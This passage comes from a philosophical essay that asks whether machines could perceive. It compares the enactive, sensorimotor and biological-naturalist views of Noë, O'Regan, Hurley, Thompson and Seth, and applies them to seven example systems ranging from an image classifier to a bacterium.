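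The 2009 argument therefore makes a reasonable case that we find minds by taking a biological view of things, but it does not show that a lifeless thing could not have a mind.

### Where interests come from

The philosophers Hans Jonas and Evan Thompson and the biologist Francisco Varela give a stronger reason for connecting mind with life, because they try to explain how anything can have interests. Jonas starts with metabolism. Unlike a stone, which lasts by staying as it is, an organism lasts only by continually exchanging material with its surroundings, and it can fail to do so.

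Varela and Humberto Maturana called a system's continual production of itself *autopoiesis*. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, describes it as the molecular self-production of a bounded individual. The standard example is a living cell. Reactions inside the cell make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. The membrane decays if the reactions stop, and the reactions stop if the membrane bursts and the chemicals disperse.

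Varela generalized this pattern into the idea of an autonomous system, in which every process enables, and depends on, some other process in the system. Ezequiel Di Paolo added that such systems are *precarious*. They fall apart unless they keep producing and maintaining themselves in difficult conditions, and their processes would run down outside the system. A robot vacuum cleaner is different because its battery and wheels do not produce each other, and both would last for years in storage.

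Thompson says that an autonomous system engages in *sense-making*, which means that things become significant through its interactions with them. Sugar, for example, becomes significant only when a cell depends on it to survive. On this account, interests exist before anyone notices them and come from ordinary chemistry, so O'Regan's comparison with vitalism does not count against Thompson's view.

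The claim that mind requires life supplies the premise that the 2009 argument lacks. It also explains where a perceiver's purposes come from, which the 2001 theory left open. A missile's purpose depends on its owner, so a missile that is good at its job would become bad at it if the army sold it for use as a fairground ride. A horse's need to eat doesn't depend on who owns the horse.

However, Varela did not limit autonomy to living bodies. He also described conversations as autonomous, and Thompson explains how later writers developed the idea. When people talk or dance together, their interaction can gain a form of autonomy and shape what each of them does next. Nobody supposes that a conversation can see, so this broader kind of autonomy can't be enough for perception. A defender could reasonably reply that a conversation has no sense organs and exists only because living people keep it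 going. But then perception requires a particular kind of autonomy, and we still need a reason to think that only living things could have it.

### What Noë takes from this tradition

In a 2021 passage that Thompson quotes, Noë says he always resisted one idea in this account of life and mind, that living beings bring forth a world, because "We make experience, not the world." But he adds that the disagreement now seems small, because experience is something we do, and doing it changes our situation. In that sense, we make the world by altering it.

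Thompson thinks Noë's sensorimotor theory had always implied a stronger claim. The psychologist James Gibson held that an animal picks up patterns in the light, which are the same whether the animal moves itself or something else moves it. In sensorimotor theory, the patterns belong to the interaction between the perceiver and the world, so a perceiver's eye movements help make a line count as straight for her. Thompson cites work by Mark Wexler, who found that people judge depth and shape differently when they produce a visual change by moving than when they receive the same change passively.

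But none of this requires a perceiver to be alive. A robot that moves its own camera along an edge helps to make the same kind of pattern, so if bringing forth a world meant only this, a robot could do it. The reason for excluding machines must come from the other part of Thompson's view, that only a precarious, self-producing system gives things significance. Noë's 2021 concession does not cover that part.

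He comes closer to it elsewhere. In the same year he tied having a world to caring and having a stake in how things are, and in 2024 he drew on Jonas. But it is Thompson who restates Noë's ideas in terms of autonomy. For example, Noë calls breastfeeding and conversation "organized activities", meaning skilful activities, rooted in biology, that no single participant directs. Thompson adds that, in Varela's language, they have a kind of autonomy. Noë relies on the idea that living things have concerns, but he does not define a mind by self-production.

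### Computers without concerns

Noë applied his view to computers in *Rage against the machine*, a 2024 essay for the online magazine Aeon. He says that computers "don't actually do anything", so they don't write, play or even compute. He argues that any intelligence in a pencil or a calculator belongs to the people who invented it and use it. In his view, computers make moves in games that grew out of human concerns, but they have no concerns of their own.

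Noë argues that scientists have forgotten that the human animal is "a creature of disturbance". Something is always bothering people, and this makes them change what they are doing. He quotes Jonas's remark that irritability is the germ of having a world. Without disturbance, Noë says, there would be no goals, tasks, care or consciousness.

Noë's claim that computers do nothing therefore follows from his claim that they have no concerns, and isn't separate evidence for it. A robot can steer round a chair without anyone operating it, but Noë would have to say that it isn't really doing anything, because nothing is at stake for it.

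Much of the essay is about the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could take a person's place in a game of typed questions and answers. Noë objects that typing makes taking part look easier for a machine than it is. A computer in Turing's sense applies fixed rules to a finite alphabet, which suits text. But speech, Noë argues, is a bodily activity that depends on feelings, needs and context, and nobody can specify it as symbols and rules. He also thinks Turing's idea of games leaves out too much. A child at a chess tournament may be sick with anxiety, and for Noë that possibility is part of what makes chess a human game.

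The point about typing works less well against robots than against chatbots. When a robot picks up a tomato, it deals with the tomato's weight and slipperiness. Noë could reply that the robot's inputs are also formal, because its camera and microphone turn light and sound into numbers. But those numbers are only part of the process inside the robot. A person who picks up a tomato also has nerve signals inside her, and Noë would not say that she deals only with signals.

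Noë's account of other minds creates a further difficulty. He credits Turing with the insight that nobody proves that the people around them think or feel. On this reading, Turing wanted machines to become so much a part of human life that people would stop asking whether machines can think, and he wasn't trying to prove that they can. This is close to what Noë says in 2009 about our practical confidence in other people. If people shared their lives with machines in the same way, he couldn't object merely that they had no proof of a machine's mind. He would need a reason based on what machines are, and his reason is that they have no concerns.

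Noë's claim that computers don't even compute is harder to defend. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* presents the opposite view, that computing existed in nature long before anyone built a computer. If that is right, a process can be a computation without anyone using it as one. But this would not give computers concerns. In 2009, Noë compared consciousness to money, because a banknote's value depends on people's practices and not on anything in the paper. The comparison might seem to favour machines, since money can also consist of metal or electronic records. But Noë could reply that a computer's intelligence belongs to it only in the way that a banknote's value belongs to the banknote, which has no use for that value.

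### Thinking and perceiving

The Aeon essay is more about thought than perception. The same is true of a January 2025 letter to *Nature* about intelligence, which Noë signed with Muñoz, Bernácer and Thompson.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) have since argued for the opposite conclusion in the same journal, answering yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide, and they reply to the objection that these models lack agency. Noë would probably reject the comparison, because he doesn't think our confidence in other people's minds rests on evidence.

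Neither side's conclusion settles whether a machine can perceive, because intelligence and perception can occur separately. A language model could be highly intelligent by Chen and colleagues' standards and still see nothing, and a fly sees although it can't answer exam questions. Noë connects the two more closely by making thought a condition of seeing. But the thought he meant there was the practical kind that animals share, whereas in the Aeon essay he mostly describes people who criticize what they are doing while they do it.

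### Does the argument exclude animals?

Noë illustrates this kind of thought with the piano. The instrument constrains a player's hands and posture, and she has to accept these constraints in order to learn. But she also resists them, and music comes out of this struggle. Similarly, people who talk to each other question one another's words and ask for explanations, which gradually changes the language. Noë says that reflection and criticism are *entangled* with the activity itself, so they are part of playing or talking rather than something people do afterwards.

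In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Computers plainly can't think* (2024), a blog post that quotes Noë's essay, Siddharth Muthukrishnan reconstructs the argument as three premises: human cognition is entangled, computer cognition is not, and nothing can think or do anything unless its cognition is entangled. He objects that the last premise is far too strong, because someone absorbed in a mathematical problem is certainly thinking even though she isn't asking whether the rules of mathematics are justified.

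Perhaps it is enough that she *could* reflect. Muthukrishnan answers that language models can reflect too, because people can ask them about the rules, and models at the time already asked for clarification when a problem was ambiguous. Another commenter suggests combining a fast, automatic system with a slower one that checks its work, and finds no argument in the essay that such a machine would lack reflective control.

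A different reply on Leiter Reports defends Noë more successfully. On this reading, machines lack struggle, which comes from wanting to succeed. A machine can't want to master the piano any more than it can want to eat, and it could want to eat only if it took in food for nourishment and this need shaped its way of being. An opponent responds that a machine that wrote its own program for learning the piano might rate Bach as hard and Busoni as diabolical. It might, but that wouldn't mean it wanted to play either of them. The opponent's better point is that nobody has adequately explained what desire in a machine would be, and that this doesn't show machines couldn't have desires.

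Shane Wilkins raises the problem of animals. A shellfish's cognition is presumably not entangled with reflection, yet something must connect what the shellfish perceives with what it does. A later commenter suggests that Noë could follow Aristotle and say that animals perceive and desire but don't reflect.

Noë needs an answer of this kind because he accepts that flies can see and that animals have worlds. Martin Heidegger, by contrast, called animals "world-poor", and Thompson criticizes him for measuring animal life against human life and describing only what it lacks. Someone who denied that machines perceive because they don't reflect would make the same mistake, and would also have to deny that flies can see.

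Reflection therefore can't be a condition for perception. The essay's remaining claim, that living things are open to disturbance and have concerns, does apply to animals. If a machine could have these traits without being able to criticize its own piano playing, that inability wouldn't show that it can't see.

### Could an artefact have something at stake?

The life requirement does not exclude artificial organisms. If chemists assembled a cell from non-living molecules, and it then made its own membrane and took in nutrients, it would be autopoietic and so count as alive, even though someone had made it. Noë's 2009 reason for saying that computers can't think would not exclude an artificial organism either, if it were a whole creature engaged with its environment.

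A colony of robots that mine metal, make one another's parts and repair their own power station is a harder case. Each activity depends on the others, and the colony would break down if they stopped. The colony therefore seems to meet Varela's conditions for autonomy and Di Paolo's condition of precariousness without having a metabolism. Anyone who insists that self-production be molecular can exclude the colony, but then needs to say why molecules matter, because the explanation of interests relied on self-production and the risk of failure, and the colony has both. It is still unclear whether any single robot would perceive anything, because the cameras belong to the individual robots, but the system that maintains itself is the colony.

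Engineers could also try to give one robot concerns without making it produce itself. A robot that has 30 per cent of its charge left, loses 1 per cent a minute and is 20 minutes from its charging station has 10 minutes to spare. A blocked corridor that forces a 12-minute detour would strand it. At 90 per cent, the same detour would hardly matter. If the robot searches more urgently for a way round as its charge falls, the blocked corridor has a significance that depends on the robot's own condition, much as sugar's significance for a cell depends on the cell's condition.

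Noë would presumably say that the robot's concern with keeping its battery charged belongs to the engineers. They did put it there, but evolution gave animals their hunger, so a concern's origin can't be what makes it the creature's own. It seems more important that a flat battery does the robot no lasting harm, since someone can recharge it the next day and it will work as before.

Engineers could give the robot something to lose by fitting a device that destroyed its memory and motors whenever the battery ran out. But it is hard to believe that the device would make the robot see, so the life requirement cannot just be about the risk of destruction.

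Defenders of the requirement can reply that the processes that keep a cell going also help determine how it responds to its surroundings, and that they would run down without one another. The device is only a penalty that someone has attached to a machine whose parts would last without it. This is a real difference between cells and current robots. But even if it explains why a cell has needs and the robot only has settings, it does not show that a thing without needs cannot perceive. The robot with the falling battery still explores, uses the effects of its movements and responds to the corridor according to its situation. Someone who accepts Noë's 2004 account can reasonably ask what more seeing the corridor would require.

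Noë could reply that the corridor is present only to a being for whom it matters, and that it doesn't matter to the robot. This is his strongest available position, and it is consistent with what he says about worlds and caring. But it depends on treating functional concerns as merely apparent. His opponents think a concern *is* whatever plays the role of a concern in guiding behaviour, and he has given them no reason to change their minds that doesn't already assume a connection between concern and life.

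Noë's own argument about brains should make him cautious about claiming that mind requires life. He calls it absurd to think that brain cells in a dish could be conscious, but he also says that how much would be needed for consciousness is an open empirical question, and that the answer might include a body and a reasonable copy of the environment. He asks how anyone can be confident in advance that nothing outside the brain is needed. The same question can be asked about his claim that consciousness needs a living thing.

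### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and challenges the assumption that computation is sufficient for it. He also identifies biases that lead people to expect consciousness in artificial intelligence.

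Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate questions, since he asks whether AI systems could be conscious *as well as* intelligent. Someone could therefore agree with Chen and colleagues that AI is already intelligent and with Seth that it is not conscious. Noë cannot accept this combination, because he counts thinking as part of consciousness and denies that computers have either.

They also disagree about perception. Seth has described it as a "controlled hallucination" based on the brain's predictions, which is close to the inner picture that sensorimotor theory rejects. Thompson argues that this view undermines itself, because if we experience only the brain's model, then the brain that scientists study must also be part of that model, and the theory no longer has a physical brain to produce it. Whether or not this objection succeeds, Seth's case against conscious machines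 doesn't assume that perceivers must explore the world. It also seems to allow that a robot could perceive without experiencing anything, if perceiving only means using sensory information to keep track of things. Noë would not call that perception, because nothing would be present to the robot.

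## Seven systems judged by each account

O'Regan writes about missiles and dishwashing robots, Noë about AlphaGo and GPT-3, and Hurley about thermostats. They rarely discuss the same machine, which makes their verdicts hard to compare. The following seven systems differ in ways that matter to at least one of the accounts:

1. A fixed image classifier takes in one photograph and gives a score for each label. Its weights no longer change, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next.
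2. A video model trained on recordings takes in a series of frames and predicts the frames that follow. To make a longer video it uses its own predicted frames as input, but nothing outside the model responds to them.
3. A multimodal model, meaning a network that handles both text and images, takes in a photograph and a typed question and writes an answer piece by piece. Each piece becomes part of the input for the next, while the photograph stays the same.
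4. A tracking camera takes in images and sends commands to a motor that turns it towards a target. Each turn shifts the target's image, and the distance that remains between the image and the centre determines the next turn.
5. A simulated agent receives computed views of a virtual room and outputs movements for a virtual body, and a simulator works out what comes into view next. The agent learned by trial and error in that room and has never controlled anything outside it.
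6. A self-monitoring robot moves around a real room with cameras and hands, and has learned how its movements change what it senses. Another program inside it keeps track of which skills it is using, reports them in words and can change what the robot does next.
7. A bacterium senses sugar in the water and either swims straight on or tumbles into a new direction. Swimming changes how much sugar reaches it, and it tumbles less often while the amount is rising.

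The video model and the multimodal model both reuse their own output as input, but neither is in a closed loop, because the output does not pass through a real or simulated world before it returns to the model. Nothing in the generated video happens independently of the model, so the video does not count as a simulated world and could never expose an error in the model's predictions.

### What Hurley's account requires

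Hurley's *The shared circuits model (SCM)*, published in 2008, after her death, starts from a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with a target, adjusts the heat and measures the result. This kind of feedback control is the lowest of five layers in her account of how simple control could develop into social thought. The tracking camera works in the same way.

The next layer adds a prediction of how the system's own output will change its input. Suppose the target is 10 degrees to the right and the camera turns 4 degrees towards it. The target should now be 6 degrees off centre, but it is 8 degrees off. A camera with only the lowest layer registers 8 degrees and turns again. A camera that had predicted 6 degrees could attribute the other 2 to the target's movement, if the prediction was sound. Hurley thinks comparisons like this help an animal distinguish what it is doing from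 what is happening around it, and so help make the difference between acting and perceiving possible.

The remaining layers concern copying other people's actions, telling oneself apart from others and considering possible actions. Hurley says a creature could distinguish its own action from its perception of the world without understanding anything about other minds. The prediction layer is therefore the natural one to check for machine perception, although she does not propose it as a test.

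Her model supports only limited verdicts. It describes subpersonal mechanisms that could *enable* a person or animal to perceive, and having such mechanisms is not the same as perceiving. She also presents it as one possible explanation of these abilities, so a missing layer does not prove that a system perceives nothing. The case for excluding systems with no feedback relies on her wider view that perception is "inherently active".

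### The verdicts

In the table, O'Regan's column shows whether a system is conscious of what it senses, and the other columns show whether it perceives. The 2009 column applies the life requirement, although Noë's argument in that book does not establish it. A verdict counts as stated only if the author gave it for that kind of system. For the bacterium, "by design" refers to how it is organized, since nobody designed it.

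| System | O'Regan | Noë, 2004 | Noë, 2009 | Hurley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No: not tuned to the effects of movement. By design; inferred | No: has no movements to understand. By design; inferred | No: not alive. In principle; inferred | No: output does not affect input. By design; inferred |
| Video model | No: not tuned to the effects of movement. By design; inferred | No: has no movements to understand. By design; inferred | No: not alive. In principle; inferred | No: no feedback from a world. By design; inferred |
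| Multimodal model | No: may think about things but has no sensory skill. By design; inferred | No: its concepts guide no bodily skill. By design; inferred | No: not alive. In principle; inferred | No: its answers do not affect the photograph. By design; inferred |
| Tracking camera | No: lacks higher-order access. By design; stated for missile guidance | Probably not: reacts without understanding. By design; inferred | No: not alive. In principle; inferred | Probably not: does not predict its own effects. By design; inferred |
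| Simulated agent | No: lacks higher-order access, though its body may be adequate. By design; inferred | Perhaps: depends on whether virtual movement is a bodily skill. Any exclusion is by design; inferred | No: not alive. In principle; inferred | Not excluded if it predicts its own effects; inferred |
| Self-monitoring robot | Yes, if it can also turn to other facts about itself and its situation. Otherwise excluded by design; conditions stated for a dishwashing robot | Probably yes: understands the effects of its movements. Not excluded; inferred | No: not alive. In principle; inferred | Not excluded if it predicts its own effects; inferred |
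| Bacterium | No: lacks higher-order access. By design; inferred from what he says about plants | Probably not: reacts without understanding. By design; inferred | Has a primitive mind because it is alive and has interests; stated. Whether it perceives is unclear | Probably not: does not predict its own effects. By design; inferred |

All the accounts exclude the first three systems, but they imply different advice for engineers. O'Regan, Hurley and the Noë of 2004 would want the networks to control something whose movements changed the networks' input. On the 2009 view, that would make no difference unless the resulting system was alive.

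The multimodal model does no better than the classifier, even though it can say that the knife is behind the tomato and describe what the back of the tomato probably looks like. Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that predicting what comes next, however many observations the predictions are based on, cannot give a system the idea of making something happen. They reserve "instrumental knowledge" for what people and animals learn from the effects of their own actions. Their letter is about what language models know and does not discuss sight, but in the 2004 account Noë similarly says that being a perceiver means implicitly understanding how movement affects sensation.

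The claim about prediction may be too strong for a network trained on records of a robot's commands and their effects. The argument is more convincing for a model trained mainly on captioned photographs, which don't record commands or their effects.

### Does the simulated agent need a physical body?

A familiar objection to simulated minds, that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, is fair for the tomato in the virtual room, which nobody can eat, but less convincing for the agent. When the agent's controller sends the command for a step to the left, the numbers it receives next really do change, and in a lawful way. If a virtual step counts as a movement, the agent has sensorimotor contingencies, and its training may have given it mastery of them.

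O'Regan's concession about a brain in a vat would make it hard for him to insist on physical movement. The agent still fails on his account, but only because it lacks higher-order access, which a physical body would not give it.

Noë's 2004 account is harder to apply. He says perception needs a body because of the skills that a body makes possible, and the agent has the skill of walking round a virtual tomato. The back of the tomato is available to the agent in roughly the way he describes, because the simulator stores its shape and colour and the agent can bring them into view by moving.

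It is less clear what the agent would be perceiving. It might perceive a structure in the computer's memory, which is real but isn't a tomato, or it might only seem to perceive a tomato, as someone does in a hallucination. Noë can't easily accept the second description, because he thinks experience depends on contact with a world, and the virtual world is the only one the agent has had contact with. If he grants that the agent has experience, he should probably say that it perceives its virtual surroundings. He could also deny that virtual steps involve a body, but then he would need to explain why physical motors matter if the skill is the same.

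Noë's 2009 book does not clearly help the agent's case. Noë suggests there that a copy of the environment might be good enough for consciousness in a dish. If so, the artificial room doesn't rule the agent out, but the agent would still be excluded, even in a robot, because it isn't a living animal.

Hurley describes her circuits by their function, which suggests that they could run in a simulation. But she says that feedback at the lowest layer operates in real space and time, and can therefore be slow. Prediction is useful partly because it saves an animal from waiting for feedback. Many simulators stop the virtual world until the agent has chosen its next action, so an agent trained in one never has to act before feedback arrives. It could still use prediction to distinguish its own effects from other events, such as a door that someone else opens. Engineers could also remove this difference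 by designing the simulator so that the virtual world keeps running while the agent decides.

Rafiee and Sutton object to relying heavily on simulation because it leaves out much of the variability of real interaction that an agent could learn from. This is a good reason to expect the agent to do badly in a real kitchen, where floors are slippery and tomatoes roll, but it does not show that the agent fails to perceive the virtual kitchen, whose laws it has learned.

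### The robot that monitors itself

The self-monitoring robot has a physical body and has learned to use it. Suppose it is sorting tomatoes by ripeness, and its monitoring program reports that the robot is using colour to choose them.

O'Regan's 2011 book seems to imply that this robot is conscious of the colour. He recalls defining consciousness of a sensory quality as cognitively accessing the fact that one is cognitively accessing one's exercise of mastery. The robot appears to have both levels of access, because its sorting program uses the colour and its monitoring program registers this. But O'Regan says his wording led to misunderstandings, because the two levels differ in how cognitive they are and in which other facts they make available.

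O'Regan's 2014 definition is more demanding. The robot must monitor its sorting and also be able to turn to other facts, such as that there are more tomatoes than yesterday. If it can report only on its sorting, it is like the dishwashing robot that prints a line about softness.

Neither Noë's 2004 account nor Hurley's requires the monitoring program. On Noë's account, if the robot understands how its movements affect its sensations and connects this with what it knows about tomatoes, it probably perceives them, whether or not it can report doing so. The higher layers of Hurley's model do include monitoring, but they monitor whether the system is holding back a movement, such as one it has just seen someone else make, or only simulating an input while it considers a possible action. This information helps the system tell its own actions from those of others, and a report about seeing red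 would not replace it.

Only the 2009 account excludes the robot if it has all these abilities. To explain what being alive would add, Noë would have to name something that the robot lacks and that a living creature with the same skills and the same grasp of its situation would have. His best candidate is concern, because the robot may know that there are more tomatoes than yesterday without caring about it.

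This objection to O'Regan is stronger than it first appears because his own examples of access include attitudes. To seem conscious, his dishwashing robot would need to be able to think, for example, that reading a book would be more pleasant. A robot without preferences could say this, but it would have no preference to report. O'Regan might reply that these are only examples and that access to other facts would be enough. But his definition includes "thoughts or attitudes", and a creature that could notice any number of facts but was indifferent to all of them seems to have less than he describes.

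Higher-order access may therefore require preferences, which would bring O'Regan closer to Noë than their statements about machines suggest. This would not show that access requires life. A preference that guides what the robot does, competes with its other goals and changes with experience would probably satisfy O'Regan. Noë would reply that such a preference is only a setting, like that of the robot that looks for its charger. The two would disagree about what counts as a real preference, and someone who accepts functional preferences as real has no further reason to require metabolism.

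### The bacterium

Both the bacterium and the tracking camera have an output that changes their next input, and both use that change to determine what they do next. The camera is arguably better at this because it can calculate which way to turn, whereas the bacterium tumbles in a random direction and tries again.

On Hurley's account, both seem to be at the lowest layer. If someone stirred sugar into the water, the amount reaching the bacterium would rise just as it does when the bacterium swims towards food. A mechanism that only compares the present amount with an earlier one cannot distinguish these cases. So the bacterium does not seem to compare predicted effects with actual ones, which Hurley associates with telling oneself from the world.

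O'Regan would also exclude the bacterium, since he rejects "organismic" feel and a bacterium is in no better position than a plant. It has no thoughts in which it could use the sweetness of sugar, and nothing else to turn its attention to. On the 2004 account, the bacterium resembles Noë's water beetle, which responds to light but shows no sign of being ready for how the light will change.

If the 2009 account says that the bacterium perceives and the camera does not, the difference must be life, because their skills are so similar. Noë says that a bacterium has interests and at least a primitive mind. In an interview on Edge, he describes life as "the way the animal is in the world", and a bacterium that seeks out sugar also has a way of being in the world.

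It is less clear whether this amounts to perceiving. Interviewed by Smallwood in *Back Talk*, Noë distinguishes consciousness in a narrow sense, such as the experience of seeing or hearing something, from mental life as a whole. A creature could have a primitive mental life without having such experiences. Noë has to allow for this, because he also says that we don't know whether living patients in a vegetative state hear a door slam. The most cautious reading is that life is necessary for perception but not sufficient.

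In *Could All Life Be Sentient*, Thompson considers a stronger claim, that every organism is sentient. This view, called biopsychism, is naturally read as also saying that *only* organisms are sentient. Thompson sets that part aside because judging it would mean considering robots that are not equivalent to organisms in the fine detail of how they work.

The claim that life is enough for perception is separate from the claim that perception requires life. Even if Thompson showed that the bacterium was sentient, he would not have shown whether the tracking camera is. Someone who doubts that bacteria feel anything can still hold that only living things do, because life may be one of several things that perception needs. Such doubts therefore count against the first claim but not the second.

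### A perceiver made of people and cameras

A defender of the classifier could object that nobody uses one by itself. Suppose a blind woman points her phone at a kitchen shelf. A classifier labels the picture and a voice says "soup". She moves the phone to the left and hears "beans". The classifier's answer now affects which picture comes next, because she hears it and moves the phone.

This is a closed loop that includes the classifier. The woman may also learn how the labels change as she moves, much as users of the vibrating device learned how the patterns on their skin changed. One spoken label at a time gives her much less information than hundreds of vibrators would, but with practice she might come to perceive where things are on the shelf.

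But the woman would perceive them, not the classifier. She chooses where to point the phone, and she knows what moving it does. The classifier processes each photograph as before. Being part of a perceiver does not make something a perceiver. Noë says that people and other animals have minds but brains don't, even though the brain is part of what lets people see, so he can hardly count a classifier in someone's phone as a perceiver. Hurley's distinction between a person and the mechanisms inside her leads to the same conclusion.

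Goddu and colleagues make a related point about language models. They argue that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic, so any knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. They think it is a mistake to suppose that a model can become the thing it models, and they call ChatGPT a "pretend subject" built by real subjects.

A tool can still perceive, however. A guide dog's owner relies on it to find the kerb, but the dog certainly sees the kerb. Unlike the woman's classifier, the dog moves its own head and knows its way around. A robot guide that did both would need a separate verdict, even if its owner used it exactly as she had used the dog.

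The reply is stronger when no single person is in charge. A city might have a thousand traffic cameras, software that flags accidents and operators who turn the cameras towards them. Each operator sees only her own screens, so if anything perceives the whole city's traffic, it must be the whole system. O'Regan would probably say that the system has no more feel than an economy, which is also complex and adaptable. Under the 2009 account, the system contains living people but would not itself count as a living being. It might even have the prediction layer in Hurley's account, if the software allows for how each camera's movement shifts the picture.

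We therefore can't rule out that a larger system perceives something that none of its members does. But if the city's system did perceive something, that would be no more reason to say that the classifier perceives than a person's sight is to say that her optic nerve does.

### The same weights in different uses

The woman's phone also shows that a network can be in a closed loop one minute and out of it the next. Engineers can run the same weights on an archive of photographs overnight and in a moving robot the next morning. This difference matters in the 2001 theory, in Noë's 2004 account, and in the views of O'Regan and Hurley, so on all of these views it is slightly misleading to ask whether a *network* perceives.

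Suppose engineers save every signal that the self-monitoring robot receives during a morning's work, then feed the signals in the same order to an exact copy of its software that has no body. If the software involves no randomness, the copy goes through the same internal states and issues the same commands. But if the robot had turned left instead of right, its next image would have been different, whereas the copy would have received the same recorded image whatever command it issued.

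Nobody could tell the robot and its copy apart by examining their weights or their activity during the run. The copy resembles the passive kitten in Held and Hein's experiment, which saw things move without controlling them, except that the copy already has everything the robot learned.

The accounts disagree about what the copy has lost. O'Regan might say it has lost nothing that matters, because it is still tuned to the laws it learned. He allows that a paralysed patient could feel things while wrongly assuming she could still move. For Hurley, the copy's predictions all come true, but only because of what the robot did, and the copy lacks the feedback on which her other layers build. Noë's 2004 account is in between, because the copy may keep the robot's know-how but has no body to use it with. O'Regan's verdicts therefore depend least on how people are using a system at the time, and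 Hurley's depend most.

The weights still matter, because they determine what a system can do once it is in a loop. Pak reports that when researchers optimize artificial agents to perform tasks, the best systems tend to represent sensory information in ways specific to action. A network trained to label dogs may be sensitive to the shape of a dog's ears but not to its distance, while a network trained to steer around dogs may be sensitive to distance but not to ear shape. Connecting the first network to wheels would create a closed loop and give the robot sensorimotor contingencies, but it might still run into the dog because it had not mastered them.

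The multimodal model is an awkward intermediate case. Some such models can call a tool that crops and enlarges part of a photograph, and they receive the enlarged part as new input. Their output therefore changes their input in lawful ways. Enlarging a region makes everything in it bigger, and moving the crop to the right shifts its contents to the left.

However, these laws apply only to pictures. No sequence of crops will show the back of the tomato, and enlarging the picture beyond its resolution only blurs it. The photograph also never changes unless the model or its user changes it, so the model has some control over its input, but that input has almost none of the independence that O'Regan thinks gives sensation its presence. If such a model has mastered anything, it is how to look over a photograph. That would be more than the classifier does, but it would not be a way of exploring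 the kitchen where someone took the photograph.

### What Rafiee and Sutton propose

Rafiee and Sutton are interested in building better artificial agents and do not judge whether any of them perceives. They take four ideas from enactive theory: experience, the inseparability of action and perception, autonomy and embodiment. They use "experience" to mean continual interaction with the world. In the full sense, this interaction is also skilful and embodied, and can go well or badly. They also draw on other traditions, and say that the similarities they find between these ideas and AI are structural and do not prove that the two are equivalent.

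They think reinforcement learning comes closest to this ideal. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Unlike the classifier, the agent gathers its own data. They also mention older examples, including Pengi, a 1987 program that played a video game by closely linking what it registered to what it did, without an explicit model of the game's world. Pengi's surroundings were virtual, so they do not seem to think that linking action and perception requires a physical body.

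Their discussion of autonomy separates whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the standard of success is its own. The classifier fails on both counts, because people supply the correct labels and the system has no way to check its answers without them. A control system such as the tracking camera can register at each moment how far it is from its target, but someone else chose the target. A simulated agent trained by reinforcement learning can also judge from the results whether an earlier action was worthwhile, but it still relies on a reward that its designers defined.

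Some researchers have tried to make the standard less external, for example by rewarding an agent for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings, so that it practises without anyone setting it a task. Rafiee and Sutton consider this progress but say that full autonomy in the enactive sense remains out of reach, because it would have to come from the agent's own organization. The designers still chose to reward this curiosity, but they can't foresee everything the agent will become curious about, so its particular goals depend partly on its own history.

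Rafiee and Sutton are dissatisfied with most robots. Many robots have separate modules for perceiving, planning and moving, so the body only carries out decisions made elsewhere. Hurley calls the corresponding picture of the mind the "classical sandwich", with thought as the filling between perception and action. She argues that minds need not be organized this way, which is a weaker claim than that nothing organized this way could perceive. Rafiee and Sutton contrast these robots with soft robots, whose flexible bodies make them easier to control. For instance, a soft hand can close around a tomato without a program that calculates the position of every finger.

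Rafiee and Sutton do not build or test a system, and they say their next step is to make the ideas precise enough to test. They want to know what would count as greater inseparability of action and perception, and which benchmarks would measure skilful engagement instead of the ability to reproduce patterns. They also ask whether embodiment requires a robot or whether a software agent with tools is enough. If tools are enough, the multimodal model with its cropping tool might already have a very limited body.

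They say that a system needs a body that sustains itself to be autonomous in the enactive sense. They ask what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery state, hardware integrity and learned competence as possible answers. They do not say whether a machine would have to be alive to meet this standard.

A robot that looked after its battery or joints would be maintaining a physical body, though not producing one as a cell does. Maintaining learned skills would require much less. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, so an agent that noticed this and went back to practise would be maintaining something it needed. The simulated agent could do that without leaving its virtual room. Someone who accepted this as self-maintenance could grant the agent a kind of autonomy, but Noë would be unlikely to accept it as life.
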